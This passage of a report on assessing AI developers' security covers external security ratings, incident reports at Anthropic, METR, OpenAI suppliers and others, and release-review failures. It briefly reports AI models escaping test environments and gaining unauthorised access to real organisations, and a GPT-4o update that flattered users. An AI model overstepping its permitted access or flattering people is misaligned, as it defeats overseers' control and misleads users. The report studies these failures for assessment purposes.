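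The comparison group probably made victims easier to identify. The researchers drew it from 2.9 million blocks of internet addresses, many of which must belong to small or obscure organisations, while organisations whose breaches reach public databases tend to be prominent. Telling a hacked retailer from a random owner of addresses is easier than predicting which of two similar retailers will be hacked. Matching victims to network measurements was also difficult. When attackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, the researchers had to use measurements for the entire network of Linode, the cloud company that hosted it. Organisations also keep many incidents quiet, so some of the supposed non-victims had probably suffered one.

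The paper also reports that the method would have caught four of the five biggest breaches of 2014, but the evidence is weaker than that sounds. At the example threshold of 0.85, Home Depot counted as caught with a score of exactly 0.85, and Target, the one miss, scored 0.84. The score plotted for the JPMorgan Chase breach belongs to Online Tech, a hosting company the bank used.

### What a flag means when breaches are rare

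When breaches are uncommon, a rater with a 90 percent true positive rate can still be wrong about most of the companies it flags. Suppose 5 percent of companies have a breach each year, and a rater with the Michigan error rates examines 10,000 of them. It flags 450 of the 500 that will have a breach and 950 of the 9,500 that won't. Only 450 of the 1,400 flagged companies, or 32 percent, have a breach that year.

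With a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, the chance that a flagged company has a breach is 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)), where b is the yearly breach rate. At a breach rate of 1 percent, this is about 8 percent. A lower false positive rate raises this chance considerably. With a true positive rate of 88 percent, a false positive rate of 4 percent and a breach rate of 5 percent, 54 percent of flagged companies have a breach.

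Flags are still useful to an insurer with thousands of customers. In the 5 percent example, a flagged company is about 55 times as likely to have a breach as an unflagged one, whose chance is 0.6 percent. But when a business drops one supplier because of a flag, there is about a two in three chance that the supplier would have had no breach that year. The supplier may still have had poor security and been lucky, since a forecast of breaches does not quite measure security practice.

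### Tests of commercial ratings

*Risky Business* (Edwards, 2019) used data on nearly 37,000 organisations from Bitsight, one of the largest rating companies. Organisations with misconfigured encryption, unsecured services or peer-to-peer file sharing had higher rates of botnet infection, in which criminals control a computer remotely. This supports the idea that bad practices cluster. But Bitsight also detects botnet infections from outside, and they are often much less serious than breaches, so the study links externally visible problems to one another rather than to breaches.

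The insurance broker Marsh McLennan had better evidence of harm in its clients' insurance claims. Its 2022 study, *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, matched Bitsight ratings, which run from 250 to 900, to about 12,000 insured organisations. For each year from 2018 to 2021, it took an organisation's rating at the start of the year and checked whether the organisation reported an attack during that year. Compared with organisations rated 750 or more, those rated 700 to 750 were 1.1 times as likely to have an incident, those rated 500 to 650 were 3.2 times as likely, and those rated 300 to 500 were 4.8 times as likely.

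The overall incident rate was 2.35 percent a year. The top band's rate must have been lower than that, since every other band was worse. The lowest band's rate was 4.8 times the top band's, so it was at most about 11 incidents per hundred organisations a year. At least 89 percent of the organisations with the worst ratings therefore reported no incidents in a typical year. At a 2.35 percent incident rate, only 18 percent of flags would be correct even with the Michigan error rates.

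The overall rating was the fifth-best predictor. The best was how quickly an organisation fixed known flaws, and how current it kept its desktop software also predicted better than the overall rating. Marsh McLennan explains that Bitsight had given its most predictive components too little weight, and reports that Bitsight planned to change the weighting.

The two large studies also disagree about encryption. Liu and colleagues found that untrusted certificates were the most informative of their five mismanagement measures, and they note that most of their incidents were attacks on websites. In the insurance data, certificates and encryption settings were more weakly linked to incidents. Which warning signs are useful seems to depend on the kind of attack, and neither study covered thefts of AI models.

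Bitsight supplied the ratings for the insurance study but did not see the claims, and it stresses that Marsh McLennan chose the method independently. Both companies still had a commercial interest in the result, since the paper advises readers to use Bitsight's measurements when buying and selling insurance. Bitsight's publicity piece, *Marsh McLennan Study*, overstates the sample by describing a comparison of 365,000 organisations. That is the number with ratings, about 30 times as many as the study could match to insurance records. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets*, which presents investment indicators that IHS Markit built from Bitsight's ratings, also reports that those ratings predict breaches.

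These studies include only breaches that somebody notices and reports, so a company with good monitoring may look worse than one that never finds its intruders. *STRisk* (2024), which adds social signals to the technical ones, cites earlier research that linked higher IT security spending to a higher risk of breach. Companies that spend more may detect more breaches, or they may be more attractive targets.

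### Four raters and one university

Different raters should roughly agree about a company's security if their ratings measure it well. In *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021) asked ten rating companies to assess the University at Albany, the researchers' employer. Four agreed to do so, and the others wanted a fee. The US National Science Foundation partly funded the study.

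| Rater | Score | Share of maximum | Rater's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 482 of 850 | 57% | High risk |
| Bitsight | 540–570 of 900 | 60–63% | Bottom 30% of education |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 of 10 | 68% | Bottom 20% of education |
| ComplyScore | 80 of 100 | 80% | B |

The percentages are not quite comparable because Bitsight's scale starts at 250, so its score for the university is only 45 to 49 percent of the way from the bottom to the top. The raters' interpretations agree more closely than their scores, since three of the four considered the university a poor performer. ComplyScore's more favorable score was preliminary, as the firm normally relies on questionnaires and documents.

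The detailed findings are harder to reconcile. Bitsight judged the university highly likely to have spam and botnet infections, while RiskRecon gave it a perfect 10 out of 10 when checking for signs of current compromise. We can't tell from one university how often raters disagree, but Keskin and colleagues reasonably advise organisations to consult more than one rater.

### Grades for AI companies

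Cybernews, a security news outlet, has graded AI companies in its Business Digital Index. The index covers seven areas, including encryption, email protection, software updates and past breaches, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Cybernews Business Digital Index Finds Only 11% of Companies Earn Top Cybersecurity Grades*. Of ten large language model providers, five received an A, OpenAI a D and Inflection AI an F. Business News Wales reports that all ten had weaknesses in their encryption settings and that only AI21 Labs and Anthropic avoided major hosting problems.

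The encryption finding is of very little use for judging AI companies. MadTechMag's *Cybernews Business Digital Index reveals major shortcomings in corporate customer data security* (2024) reports that the same index found such problems at 99 percent of all organisations, and a test that nearly everybody fails can't separate careful companies from careless ones. A good result for hosting also doesn't rule out other kinds of leak, such as Anthropic's exposed drafts in March 2026.

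The index attributed 1,140 incidents to OpenAI, which Tech.co reported under the headline *Study: OpenAI Has Been Breached More Than 1000 Times*. According to ComplexDiscovery's *AI at Risk*, most of these were passwords that malware had stolen from users' own devices, and OpenAI's systems were not at fault. A service with many users will have many stolen passwords however well it protects its servers, so if those passwords lowered OpenAI's grade, its D partly reflects how many users it has.

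A larger Cybernews study covered 52 of the 60 most popular AI tools in February 2025. Security Magazine's *Data Security Risk* (2025) reports that 33 percent earned an A, 41 percent a D or F, and 84 percent had suffered a breach. Security Today's *Analysis of AI Tools Shows 85 Percent Have Been Breached* (2025) explains that Cybernews chose the tools by website visits. The sample therefore may not represent the companies that train advanced models.

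In 2026 Cybernews published a different product, the AI Trustworthiness Ranking, which covers 500 companies in 36 countries. Security averaged 32 out of 100, the lowest of its four categories. But according to Orosa's *Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Firms, Security Only Averages 32 of 100*, the security category only checks whether a company has a bug bounty programme, a recognised security certificate (ISO 27001 or SOC 2) and a web page about trust. This is closer to scoring a company's published policies than to scanning its systems, and a company with excellent internal security but none of these three things would score zero.

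Security also makes up only 20 percent of the total, while public reviews make up 35 percent. A company that scored zero on security could therefore still total 80, above the 75 needed for the title "AI Trustworthiness Leader". Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?* reports average scores of 56 for companies with up to ten employees and 82 for those with more than 5,000. Large companies may be more secure, but they can also more easily afford certificates and a bug bounty. Orosa adds that two of the four members of the ranking's advisory board work for the company that owns Cybernews.

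Compare the Cloud's *Security Scores Average 32/100 as Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Companies on Trustworthiness* defends the use of public information on the grounds that customers can realistically check it without a supplier's help. That is a fair reason for a customer to use the scores when drawing up a shortlist, but it doesn't make the security score evidence of how well a company protects its models.

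### A few developers and stronger attackers

A security score is hard to test on the leading AI developers because there are so few of them. Ten developers with a 5 percent yearly breach rate would suffer about five breaches in ten years. Five breaches are too few to estimate the score's true positive rate, and by the end of the decade the companies, the attackers and probably the scoring formula would have changed.

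There is also no good reason to apply the 5 percent figure to AI developers. If determined attackers breach half of the leading developers in a year, a developer that the Michigan method does not flag would still have a 10 percent chance of a breach, even if the method's error rates stayed the same. They might well differ, because Liu and colleagues state that their method does not aim to predict highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives, and give the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures as an example. The method gave Sony a high score of 0.90, but one success is weak evidence when the method also flags a tenth of organisations without a reported incident.

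State attackers also skew the data used to train a score. Insurance claims capture ransomware well because the criminals announce themselves. A spy who copies model weights wants to stay hidden, and a victim who doesn't notice the theft won't file a claim. A score trained on claims could therefore predict ransomware very well without anyone knowing whether it predicts theft of weights.

The most valuable systems at an AI developer are also the hardest to observe from outside. A rater can inspect the company's websites, mail settings and login pages, but the computers that hold model weights should have no public address. If the developer rents them, their addresses may belong to a cloud company, as in the Mansfield case. Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan research finds cyber incident response planning reduces breach likelihood* reports that later Marsh McLennan research linked fewer breaches to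 wider use of software that detects attacks on staff computers and of login methods that resist phishing. A scan can't reliably measure either, and it can't show whether a bribed employee could copy the weights.

Security scores are little help in choosing between developers that all score well. In the insurance study, organisations rated 700 to 750 had only 1.1 times the risk of those rated above 750. If the leading developers all score near the top, as large technology companies with professional web teams might, the differences between their scores could be mostly noise.

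### What the raters reply

Liu and colleagues argue that every major organisation should assume that it is somebody's target, so the important question is how easily an attacker could succeed. This is a good reason to use outside scores to assess the risk from attackers who take the easiest way in. Weak public systems would expose an AI developer to any attacker, and any competent scanner could see DeepSeek's open database. But strong public systems provide only limited reassurance, because a well-resourced attacker can try another route.

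Bitsight's chief executive, Stephen Harvey, said in Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* that Marsh McLennan's findings "confirm the value" of the company's ratings. The findings do support using the ratings to compare large groups of insured companies. Unlike most inside assessments, outside ratings also measure every company in the same way, as often as daily, without needing permission. A sudden fall in one developer's score, or an old flaw that stays open for months, could justify a question to the company even if the score is a poor forecast. Company Watch promises that the score is "predictive of breach", but it also recommends, more modestly, using outside signals to complement a customer's internal controls.

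The market may be moving away from single-number security scores. In *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026), Forrester expects the influence of ratings to diminish and notes that scanning external infrastructure "can only tell you so much". Customers increasingly use rating services to monitor their suppliers, and AI developers could do the same. The evidence applies better to these suppliers than to the developers themselves, because a developer's contractors and software suppliers are mostly ordinary companies like those in the studies.

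## Incident reports on exposed data and stolen keys

An incident report can contain facts that no outside scan measures, such as whether anyone read the alerts and how long a stolen key stayed in use. Some reports come from the organisation that had the lapse, others from a reporter, a supplier or the intruder, and they rarely cover the same ground. An assessor can compare them by asking the same questions of each:

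- What failed? "Hackers got in" describes the attackers. A useful answer identifies the setting, program or procedure that let them in.
- Who noticed first?
- How long did the exposure last, and how long did any theft that followed it go on?
- Which control should have caught it? The organisation may have lacked the control, or had one that did not cover the system in question.
- What did the organisation repair: the one hole, or the practice behind it?
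- What did it disclose, and when?

The question about controls needs judgement, because few organisations name the check that they should have had.

### Anthropic's unpublished files

On 26 March 2026 Fortune magazine told Anthropic that strangers could retrieve unpublished files from its content management system, the software in which staff prepare and store web pages. Nolan, who first reported the exposure, wrote that the exposed material included close to 3,000 files linked to Anthropic's blog that had never appeared on its news or research pages. Many were discarded images and logos, but the files also included plans for an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives, an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos.

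Two outsiders, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found the exposed documents, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic restricted access on the day Fortune contacted it. The company blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools were not involved.

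"Human error" is probably accurate but explains very little, since people choose every configuration. An assessor would want to know why one person's oversight was enough to publish a confidential draft, and why nobody at Anthropic noticed the exposure before others did.

iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, an independent reconstruction, gives a more specific explanation. By default the system let anyone read published content without logging in. Some websites need this because their pages fetch content from the visitor's browser, but Anthropic's did not work that way, so the company probably could have switched the feature off at no cost. The reconstruction suggests that someone at Anthropic marked the draft as published inside the system, although no web page displayed it, and that an outsider monitoring the system saw it. This is an inference from public traces, made without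 Anthropic's records.

Fortune instead attributed the exposure to a default that made each uploaded file public. If that was the main cause, Anthropic was relying on its staff to remember the setting with every upload. A single check at installation would have prevented the leak if the cause was one setting for the whole system. Either way, Anthropic could have discovered the problem by requesting files from its own system without logging in.

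The Mythos draft dated from 13 March, so outsiders could probably read it for 13 days. Older files may have been open for much longer, but Anthropic gave no start date in the statements Fortune quoted. In those statements, Anthropic said the files contained no customer data and nothing about core infrastructure, but it did not address who else had downloaded them.

The first repair was incomplete. Anthropic had apparently deleted the draft, but the system kept old versions of deleted documents and still gave them to anyone who requested them. The investigator behind the reconstruction emailed Anthropic about this at 10 pm on 26 March. The company replied nine minutes later and had blocked all access without a login by the next morning. That was a very good response to a report, but Anthropic had not fully tested its first repair, even though it knew that day that outsiders were looking.

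The leak is weak evidence of how Anthropic protects its model weights, which should be on separate systems. It is better evidence of how the company checked the default settings of software it bought. Companies with far more experience make similar mistakes. Nolan notes that Apple revealed iPhone names on its own website in 2018, hours before the launch, and left debugging files on its App Store site in 2025.

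### METR's stolen key

METR, a non-profit that tests what developers' AI models can do, often gets access to them before release. Its security lapses do not count against any developer's record, but they matter to developers because a thief could try to reach an unreleased model through METR.

METR (2026) published a post-mortem of two incidents on 31 August. In the first incident, which happened in March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The application was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI tool had written much of it from plain-language instructions. Its login check silently failed, leaving the server open to anyone for several days.

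METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of new websites, such as certificate transparency logs, for names suggesting AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key. They also added a login key to the server, which made it possible to return after the original security hole had closed.

Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen API key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. That figure is the credits' commercial value, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR lost no money because the model's developer had supplied the credits for free.

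METR gives three reasons for not noticing:

1. Its staff were used to heavy usage and strange errors. Large evaluations of unreleased models produce many rate-limit errors, which normally mean that someone has sent too many requests, but METR had learned that many of them were spurious.
2. Its usage dashboard did not show all users the data on rate-limited requests.
3. It was not paying for the credits, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and METR had no way to set a limit on keys of this kind.

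The first and third reasons may apply even more strongly at AI developers. Their staff routinely run very large jobs, and a team using its own company's models may never receive a bill. Anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal use, works poorly when normal use is erratic.

METR (2026) described its security controls on 17 February, about a month before the theft. METR said it restricted most services to approved devices, sent logs from "most platforms" to a central monitoring system, and automatically escalated alerts that staff had not resolved within 12 hours. It also held a SOC 2 Type I certificate, an auditor's opinion on the design of controls on one production platform as of 1 August 2025 (METR, *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*, 2025). All of this could have been true even if a researcher's personal server was outside the protected systems. But a reader of the February description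 would still have had good reason to expect METR to notice a stolen key in less than three weeks.

METR divides its data and keys by sensitivity, and this control worked. This researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential information, so the stolen key gave access only to models the public could already use. An assessor should give METR credit for this, because separating access is meant to limit the damage when another control fails.

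METR's response also went beyond the one server. After revoking the researcher's access and replacing the credentials, METR had its security consultancy, Calif, check for wider damage. It then tightened its rules on putting METR credentials on personal machines, introduced a formal review for researchers who want to put applications online, and added spending alerts where it could.

### METR's public query tool

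In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR saw them try passwords stolen from other sites, scan newly launched services and send fraudulent messages to staff. AI agents did much of the searching. METR turned off nearly all its public services and cut off internal access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

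Around the same time, METR's public website for reading evaluation transcripts had a tool that accepted database queries. The tool was supposed to return only public data, but a bug made unpublished results accessible too. METR had meant to keep only results from non-sensitive models in that database, but had accidentally included some from sensitive ones. Without that mistake, the data exposed by the bug would have been much less valuable.

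METR took the tool offline when it first responded to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, even though staff were on high alert. An independent researcher eventually found and reported the bug, and METR removed the tool again and paid a bounty.

The attackers had sent requests to the tool before METR knew about their campaign. METR found no indication that the attackers had discovered the bug. It argues that to read the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to exploit the bug, identify the right files and download them without causing any error messages. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how complete the records were. METR later increased its logging of database queries, which suggests that the records had gaps.

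METR waited about five months to publicly disclose the March incident and nearly four months to disclose the May one. It told the AI company that had supplied the stolen key much earlier, while METR was still responding to the incident. METR says several AI companies saw the post before publication and that their feedback led to minor wording changes.

### Breaches that began at a supplier

OpenAI used the company Mixpanel to analyse activity on its website for API customers. On 8 November 2025, Mixpanel detected a smishing campaign, which uses text messages to trick people into giving criminals access. An attacker exported data that included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, 17 days after detecting the campaign,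 and OpenAI published its notice the next day.

OpenAI emphasised that nobody had breached its own systems and that no chats, passwords or API keys had leaked. But OpenAI had chosen what data to send to Mixpanel, and it could probably have measured website use without sharing its customers' names and email addresses. It stopped using Mixpanel and promised to review its other suppliers. In December it corrected its notice, which had mentioned only API users, to say that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users.

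In 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program for connecting applications to AI services. The infected versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, but they appear to have led to a breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach and called itself one of thousands of companies affected, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

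The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor did not confirm this, and it remained unclear whether the thieves had learned anything about its customers' training methods. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected companies because of its hacking abilities. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's explanation that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information from the Mercor breach about Anthropic's past practices to guess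 where the model was located. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of access beyond that environment.

If Bloomberg's account is right, a contractor's login gave access to a model the contractor was not supposed to use, and the main obstacle was knowing where to look. Checking each user's permission would have been a much stronger barrier. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Fortune that a leak was likely because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He argued less convincingly that if a random forum had got in, China must have too. That does not follow, because the forum had an insider's login.

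Anthropic's own monitoring did better in a third case. Cathedral, a start-up that sells cyber operations to the US government, spent several days trying to break into Anthropic directly under the company's bug bounty programme. It then used AI agents, which found a way in through third-party business software in under 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages, but no source code or model weights. Cathedral reported the activity in early October 2026, and Anthropic said that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had already flagged "some of" the activity, which implies that it missed the rest.

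Both sides have an interest in how the public sees this case, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Inc. Russia, citing The Washington Post, reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and hiding part of its activity, and that Cathedral disputed this, saying it had kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic managed its software suppliers. Anthropic had kept the affected services off until their makers confirmed the repairs.

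Suppliers can also be slow to work out what they have lost. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, found on 6 October 2026 that someone had misused its internal credentials. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, David (2026) traces incidents at three Fireworks customers to the company. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had issued Fireworks a key, which the attacker used to open a storage bucket of records from coding agents. The attacker then used further credentials in those records to tamper with a software extension that Cursor distributed.

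Fireworks notified another customer, the note-taking company Notion, on 2 November. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack*, Fireworks at first believed that only synthetic test data was affected, warned on 6 November that real customer records might have leaked, and confirmed the list of those affected two days later. Notion had cut its connection on the morning of 3 November, when the incident still looked harmless. It is unclear whether Fireworks had waited four weeks to warn Notion, because *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes this as a second incident.

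Headlines can make a supplier's breach look like a developer's. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) describes a breach of a programming tool's console that may have exposed users' API keys. Those keys give access to the three developers' services, but the incident is not evidence of a weakness at any of them.

### The cases compared

The controls in this table are judgements based on the published accounts. "Unknown" means that no public account gives an answer.

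| Case | What failed | Who noticed first | How long it lasted | Control that should have caught it | Repair | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's website files, March 2026 | Publishing system open by default | Outside researchers and a reporter | About 13 days for the Mythos draft; unknown for the rest | Testing what strangers can read | Access closed in two steps, the second after another outsider's email | Fortune, 26 March |
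| METR's stolen key, March 2026 | Login that failed open; key kept on a personal server | METR | Server open for several days; key used for three weeks | Review before going online; usage alerts | New rules, reviews and alerts | METR, 31 August |
| METR's query tool, May 2026 | Bug in the tool; sensitive data in the wrong database | Independent researcher | Unknown | Testing the tool before restoring it | Public services separated from internal ones | METR, 31 August |
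| OpenAI and Mixpanel, November 2025 | Supplier's accounts, after fraudulent text messages | Mixpanel | Unknown; OpenAI received the data 17 days after detection | Sending the supplier less personal data | OpenAI dropped Mixpanel | OpenAI, 26 November |
| Access to Mythos, April 2026 | Contractor's login that reportedly opened too much | Unknown; Bloomberg made it public | From launch day until at least 21 April | Checking each user's permission | Unknown | Bloomberg, 21 April |
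| Anthropic and Cathedral, autumn 2026 | Flaws in suppliers' business software | Anthropic, in part | Unknown; access cut on the day Anthropic detected it | Limits on what connected software can reach | Services off until suppliers confirmed repairs | The Washington Post |
| Notion and Fireworks AI, autumn 2026 | Misused credentials at the supplier | Fireworks AI | Unknown | Sending the supplier fewer chat records | Notion cut off Fireworks AI | Notion, November |

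The record is weakest on dwell times. Only METR's March incident has rough durations for both the exposure and the theft, and METR gives no exact dates. This leaves almost no data for calculating how long developers take, on average, to notice lapses.

The "who noticed" column overstates, by an unknown amount, how often outsiders find problems before the organisation does. A lapse that a reporter discovers is very likely to become public, while one that a company finds and fixes itself may never do so. Outsiders do find many problems, though. In September 2026, for example, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI.

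Some patterns are harder to explain by selective publication. Keys and data were often kept in places that the organisation's main controls did not cover, such as a personal server, a third-party publishing system or a supplier's storage. Old systems also cause problems. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) describes an attacker who entered through a flaw in software for running AI models, then reached 18 agents on an outdated installation and a system behind a chat feature that NEAR AI had already deprecated. METR shut down old infrastructure after its incidents.

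### Why candid organisations look worse

Counts of published incidents can make a careless organisation look much more secure than a careful one, because they depend on how many incidents an organisation has, what share it notices and what share of those it discloses. Suppose a careful organisation has 4 incidents a year, notices 75 percent of them and publishes all those it notices. It will publish 3 a year. If a careless organisation has 12 a year, notices 25 percent and publishes 10 percent of those, it will publish 0.3 a year, or about one every three years.

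As with breach statistics, organisations that look harder find more to report, so a developer may have nothing to report because it never checked. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, in an incident known as the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then reviewed its own test records and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

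A company that says nothing about an exposure can also stay out of search results, as did the unnamed company with about 1,000 exposed models in Wiz's study. After researchers at Dragos showed that someone was reading prompts sent through AI hosting companies, the routing service OpenRouter removed three providers. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither Dragos nor OpenRouter named them. The article names Phala, Together AI and Novita because they had posted disclosures, but it does not link them to the removals.

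Mixpanel's case shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* lists repairs but omits how many people the breach affected and what kinds of data the attacker took. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* notes that OpenAI provided more detail than Mixpanel, which had lost the data.

The law requires companies to report only some of these incidents. The European Union's data protection regulation generally requires a company to tell a regulator within 72 hours of learning about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. A company may not have to report leaked launch plans or a stolen key that opens only public models. Internal warnings can stay private for years. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reported in November 2026 on complaints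 that OpenAI staff had begun making before ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

A candid report about a stolen key, such as METR's, does not prove that an organisation has good security. An organisation could also build a reputation for openness by publishing only its harmless incidents. A reasonable test of openness is whether a report includes facts that embarrass the organisation. METR did not have to reveal that it had restored a faulty tool during an attack, or that three weeks of theft had gone unnoticed. An organisation that was only managing its image would probably have left both out.

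An assessor with inside access can avoid much of the bias by asking for the organisation's list of incidents, including unpublished ones. METR, for example, keeps a log of confidentiality slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong. If a large developer's log is empty, it more likely failed to record its mistakes than made none.

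## Failures of release checks and test-environment checks

Some incidents begin when a company decides to publish software, change a chatbot's instructions or start a test. The company could have checked for problems first, so these incidents reveal more than most about its deployment review. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers released things by mistake, and several tested their models' hacking ability in environments they wrongly assumed were cut off from the internet.

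### What a deployment review contains

Before a company publishes an update to a programming tool, the review needs a named owner who is responsible for the release and can postpone it. The owner works through a checklist, which should include whatever went wrong last time. A second approver, who did not write the update, reads it and can reject it.

A technical gate is a program that blocks publication unless certain conditions are met, such as the second approver having signed off and the package containing only the expected files. Without a gate, an employee in a hurry can skip all the other safeguards. In a staged rollout, the company first gives the update to perhaps 1 percent of users and watches what happens. Rollback means returning everyone to the previous version.

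Staged rollout and rollback work against faulty behaviour, such as a chatbot giving bad advice, because the company can withdraw the product. They are nearly useless against leaks, since withdrawing a secret file doesn't remove the copies strangers have already made. The checks before publication therefore have to catch any secret files.

Test environments need the same kind of review as releases. The check before a test starts might be a short program that tries to reach an outside website from inside the environment and blocks the test if it succeeds. Instead of a rollback, test environments need a switch that stops every run at once, and someone on duty with the authority to use it.

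### Working backwards from what got through

Outsiders rarely see a developer's checklist, but when a problem gets through, they can ask which check would have stopped it and whether the company lacked, bypassed or overruled that check.

Suppose a gate that inspects packages stops 95 percent of packaging mistakes, and an assessor thinks 90 percent of developers have such a gate. If developers with and without the gate make these mistakes equally often, a developer that publishes a mistake has only a 31 percent chance of having the gate: 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1). The figures are invented, but they show why one easily prevented mistake can be good evidence that a developer lacks the gate, even though a single lapse is usually weak evidence about a company that makes thousands of changes.

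The inference is much weaker when the check is unreliable. If the check stopped only 30 percent of mistakes, the same calculation would give 86 percent, barely below the assessor's initial estimate.

### Claude Code's source code

In March 2026 Anthropic published a version of its programming tool, Claude Code, that included the tool's source code. Companies normally distribute such programs in a form that is hard for people to read, but this package exposed around 500,000 readable lines in roughly 1,900 files, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. A post on X made the leak public, days after drafts in Anthropic's content management system were exposed.

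The package contained no model weights, and Anthropic said it exposed no customer data or credentials. But much of Claude Code's value lies in its harness, the software that directs the model's use of tools, and the leak allowed competitors to study it. Anthropic described the leak as a packaging problem "caused by human error, not a security breach", but it was still a security lapse because Anthropic published something it had meant to keep private.

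Roy Paz of LayerX Security, who reviewed the leak for Fortune, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards did not include an effective check of the package's contents. That is arguably worse than a shortcut, which might be one person's mistake, because a missing check affects every release.

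Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, and that Anthropic removed it. Any other changes Anthropic made then did not prevent the same kind of leak 13 months later. After the second leak, Anthropic promised measures to prevent another.

### xAI's unauthorised prompt change

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. Users noticed within hours. The following day xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. xAI said the change broke its policies and bypassed its code review process for prompts.

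xAI required a second person to approve changes to Grok's prompt, but no technical control enforced this, so whoever made the change could put it live without approval. xAI more or less conceded this when it promised measures to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

A similar incident had already occurred in February 2025, when users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. If xAI had treated this as a fault in its release process, it could have added the gate three months earlier.

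xAI's fixes in May did not prevent another failure in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. Checking changes to the main prompt is little help if other code can change the instructions the model receives.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI reviewed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, before releasing it. The update scored well in tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

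OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. It turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should not have. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began a rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. In a post-mortem the following week, OpenAI said that it had weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers and that launching was the wrong call.

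In this case the company overruled a check, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The staged rollout was also falsely reassuring. People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measured whether users liked the model could easily have favoured sycophancy.

OpenAI could have delayed the release until the testers had turned their vague objection into a test. Its decision to go ahead is still easier to defend than releasing a package full of source code, because a company that stopped every release when a tester felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI afterwards said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement. An assessor could check that promise by asking for examples of launches that testers had stopped.

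The update shows how the company handled a dissenting reviewer, which also matters for security reviews, although it leaked nothing and so was not the same kind of lapse as a database left open. The company's rollback worked within a day, and its explanation was unusually frank.

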